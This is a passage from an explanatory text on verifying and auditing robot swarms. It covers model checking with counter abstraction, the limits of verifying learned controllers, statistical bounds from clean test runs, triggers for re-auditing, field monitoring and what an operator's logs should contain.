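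In a team of five, one robot is 20% of the swarm, so a rule that "fewer than 10%" of robots may be stationary outside the delivery area does not allow any robot to be stationary there. An auditor should convert percentages into whole robots for each team. The physical trials gathered evidence only about the fire exit. Their recordings would have been poor evidence about stationary robots, because the cameras sometimes lost a robot when it was under a carrier, once for 22.8 seconds, more than twice as long as a robot may stand still.

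### Counting robots instead of naming them

Model checking covers every state that a mathematical model of the swarm can reach, whereas simulation covers only the runs someone chose to make. If a rule can be broken, the software returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of states that leads to the violation. In one counterexample from the cloakroom model, a robot was in the red zone by step 11. Probabilistic model checking also calculates how likely a violation is. PRISM, the program used for the cloakroom, is a common tool for this.

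Swarms are difficult to verify formally because they have so many possible states. If each of 20 robots can be doing one of five things, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, cite PRISM models with up to about 10 billion states. They avoid the problem with counter abstraction, which records how many robots are in each state but not which ones. This reduces the 95 trillion combinations to 10,626. It works because the robots follow identical rules, so swapping two of them makes no difference to the model.

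Take a team of four robots that each drop or collect items. Naming the robots gives 16 combinations, while counting the droppers gives five, from zero to four. Suppose that every minute each robot has a 10% chance of changing jobs, independently of the others. Starting with two droppers, the team has none a minute later only if both droppers change and neither collector does:

0.1² × 0.9² = 0.0081

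The chance that the team will have no dropper in the next minute is less than 1%. But the model checker can follow the counts for 60 steps, and the chance that the team will have no dropper at some point in the next hour is about 70%. An auditor who looked only at the one-minute figure would badly underestimate the risk.

In a real leafcutter swarm, the chance of changing jobs depends on the cache, so the model would also have to include the number of items there. With up to 50 items, the model would still be tiny, with 5 × 51 = 255 states.

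A model that only counts the robots in each state can miss problems. Konur and colleagues round the average number of robots moving between states to a whole number. In the example above, as many robots start dropping as stop on average, so a model of this kind would predict two droppers forever and miss the 70% risk. Counts also can't show that a dropper and a collector have swapped jobs, or that one robot always does the worst job. Checking for either requires a model that tracks each robot, or a separate counter for each type of robot.

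Ideally, an operator would have a proof that a rule holds for any number of robots. Lomuscio and Pirovano explain in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* that no algorithm can always decide whether a rule holds for every swarm size. Their method sometimes proves that it does, sometimes finds a size at which it fails, and sometimes gives no answer.

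In one of their examples, robots move along a track and should stop in a target area. Some have unreliable position sensors, and when one of these robots stops, it signals the robots without sensors to stop too. Each extra robot with a sensor could send a false signal, so the risk that a robot without one stops in the wrong place rises with the size of the team. The model already had 15.7 million states with seven sensor-equipped robots.

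Proving how a swarm will behave can also depend on how precisely the robots' starting times are known. In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), Schupp, Leofante and colleagues studied simple robots that adjust their timing until they all flash together. With exact starting times, they proved that 280 robots would synchronise. When each starting time could vary within a range of 1% of the flashing cycle, the analysis could not finish for three robots within its one-minute limit.

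### Why learned controllers are harder to verify

The cloakroom robots have a short list of states and rules for moving between them. A neural network instead turns sensor readings into actions through thousands or millions of weights, and has no ready-made list of states to count. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that even checking whether a network can choose an unsafe action within a given range of inputs is NP-hard. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the network.

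Such a check also covers only one decision, so a controller that passes it at every step can still fail after many steps as small errors add up. If the controller has memory, the verifier must also determine which memory states can occur in operation. In a team, the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots.

Marzari and colleagues leave open when checking each robot separately is enough to show that the team is safe. For emergent roles, it often won't be enough. Each leafcutter robot behaves reasonably when it collects from a well-stocked cache, but the cache will run out if all four keep collecting from it.

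One workaround is to verify a simpler copy of the controller. Farooq and Iqbal fitted decision trees to the networks of a drone team and translated the trees into PRISM models. The models had 142,000 states for three drones, 1.28 million for five and 9.87 million for seven. Analysis took 18 minutes for three drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven, even though they checked collisions one pair of drones at a time.

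Adding up the collision risks for all pairs gives an upper limit on the team's risk, but this limit becomes less useful as the team grows. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so a risk of 0.03% per pair gives a limit of 1.35%. This is above the 1% that Farooq and Iqbal allow, even though every pair is safe on its own. Checking pairs also doesn't work for a rule such as "at least one robot must be dropping items", which applies to the whole team.

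A result for the trees may not hold for the networks they copy. The trees and networks disagreed on 2.1% of decisions, which gives an upper bound of 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 on the added probability of a failure over a full run. This bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal therefore relied on testing for evidence that the result carried over. They ran the original networks 10,000 times and found collisions in 0.2% of runs, close to the 0.3% calculated from the trees.

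### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a swarm fails in a proportion p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the limit is therefore about 1%.

| Runs, all without failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
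|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 300 runs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. A tester who plans to allow one failure needs 473 runs to get back to 1%. The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance, or they may be tempted to add runs until the record looks good enough.

The limit on failure risk applies only to a run of the tested length. An eight-hour shift contains 144 periods of 200 seconds. If each period carried an independent 1% risk of failure, about 76% of shifts would have at least one failure. An operator who needs reliable shifts should test whole shifts or require a much lower failure rate for short runs.

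Repeating a run does not always add evidence. A controller that makes no random choices, in a simulator without noise, does the same thing every time it starts from the same positions, so 300 repeats count as one run. The runs should vary as real use does, including in starting positions, the arrival of work and battery levels. If the auditor spreads 300 runs evenly over three floor plans, each plan gets 100 runs and a limit of about 3%.

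The result also applies only to the tested controller, number of robots and environment. To make a claim about the training method, the auditor has to count controllers instead of test runs. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes checks on 10 independently trained policies for each task, including one in which robots push a box together. Checking 10 policies is better than checking one, but even if all 10 had passed, the next training run could still have up to a 26% chance of producing one that fails.

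### When to audit again

Two changes to a swarm can each be safe alone but cause a failure together, so testing them separately can miss the problem. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) used formal verification to check whether robots on a grid that lose contact with each other always regain it. Three robots always regained contact on a four-by-four grid, as did two on a five-by-five grid, but three robots on the larger grid could stay separated.

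*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, raises the general question of whether a property proved for n robots also holds for one more or one fewer. It says that researchers are actively studying how many working robots a swarm needs at minimum. Until someone proves otherwise for a particular swarm, its operator should treat the following events as reasons for a new audit.

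| Event | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The same settings can produce a different division of labour | Everything that tests the controller |
| More or fewer robots | Roles may appear, disappear or become unbalanced | Role measurements and safety tests at the new size |
| New layout | Travel times, bottlenecks and starting places change | The same tests in the new layout, with the real number of robots |
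| New reward | Different roles may now pay | The prediction from the reward, then everything after retraining |
| Loss of robots | Nobody may take over an essential job | Removal tests, starting with the smallest team allowed to work |

A new reward has no effect on a finished controller until the developer retrains it, unless the robots keep learning while they work. If they do, there is no fixed controller to audit, so the operator should freeze learning between audits or limit what it can change, and regularly test versions of the controller.

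Repeating the audit every time a robot leaves to charge would be impractical, so the original audit should cover a range of swarm sizes. If a site uses 16 to 20 robots, the auditor can test all five sizes, since behaviour may not change steadily between the smallest and largest. At 300 runs per size, this takes 1,500 runs, which is feasible in many simulators but rarely with real robots. The operator then needs a new audit only when the number of working robots falls outside that range.

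### Monitoring robots in the field

Some changes, such as wheel wear or a shift in the mix of goods, happen without anyone deciding on them. The operator has to monitor the swarm during use to catch them.

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports field experiments in which real robots checked for collisions while they moved. The researchers deliberately tried to cause 140 collisions. The software detected all of them an average of 3.2 seconds in advance, and the robots avoided every one. If the attempts were independent, the rate of missed collisions could still be as high as about 2%. Earlier work had tested the method only in simulation. The researchers found that the method's effectiveness depended heavily on the robots' hardware and that it needed extensive data from real use.

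Monitoring roles is harder than monitoring collisions. Everyone can agree on what a collision is, and the software can predict one from only a few seconds of data. To recognise a change of role, it needs several minutes of activity and a record of what was normal during the audit. That record can also supply the normal ranges for the supervisors' display.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares several case studies in robot assurance, including an industrial one called ARIAC, where engineers monitored safety rules during realistic work. It lists moving from such benchmarks to real industrial sites as an open problem.

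The experiments on emergent roles used simulations and small laboratory teams, so they can't show how often unplanned roles appear in commercial warehouses or drone fleets. Operators have to gather that evidence on site, and should begin where unexpected behaviour would do little harm. For the cloakroom, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest first using the robots in a controlled storage area where they can't obstruct the emergency services, with a way to shut down the whole swarm.

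### What to log

Suppose robot 3 stops dropping items at 10:15 and starts to collect them, and two hours later the cache runs out. An investigator needs to know what the robot did, what it sensed, which controller it was running and what the rest of the swarm was doing. The log should therefore contain:

- the version of each robot's controller, its identifying number and any settings applied after training, such as speed limits;
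- the robot's observations, memory, chosen action and the action it actually carried out, including any change made by a shield;
- the random numbers the controller used, without which the investigator may be unable to replay its choices;
- messages, with the times at which robots sent and received them;
- physical events, such as picking up or releasing an item, with the item's number and location;
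- store levels, battery levels, faults, and robots joining or leaving;
- commands from people, and the alarms and role labels on their screens at the time;
- the version of the floor plan and of the rules for labelling roles.

The robots' logs need a common clock. In the cloakroom trials, position data from different robots arrived at different and irregular times, so the researchers had to match each robot's readings to the nearest second. That is accurate enough to follow a robot between jobs, but not to tell which of two robots reached a doorway first. Where data are missing, the log should show a gap instead of repeating the last known value.

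The volume of data is manageable if the robot stores numbers rather than video. Recording a hundred four-byte numbers ten times a second produces 4 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a robot would fill the 2 gigabytes allotted to it in the AERoS example in almost six days of continuous work. Robots that navigate by camera need far more space, so the operator might keep only the images from the few minutes before and after a role change or an alarm.

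Longo recommends recording where data came from and how the software transformed them, along with model versions and events during operation. The logs should also be tamper-evident, so an investigator can tell whether someone has altered them. This matters most when the developer, the operator and the person supervising the swarm could blame one another for a failure.

Investigators can use a log to establish who was responsible only if the organisation has already decided who answers for what. Longo proposes a table that matches each person's duties to their actual authority and to the records that show how they carried out those duties. For a swarm, the developer could answer for the training record, the site manager for changes to the layout or number of robots, and the supervisor for responses to alarms. If the site manager added four robots at 9:00 without a new audit and the supervisor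 missed an alarm at noon, the log should show both, so that the inquiry also examines the manager's decision.
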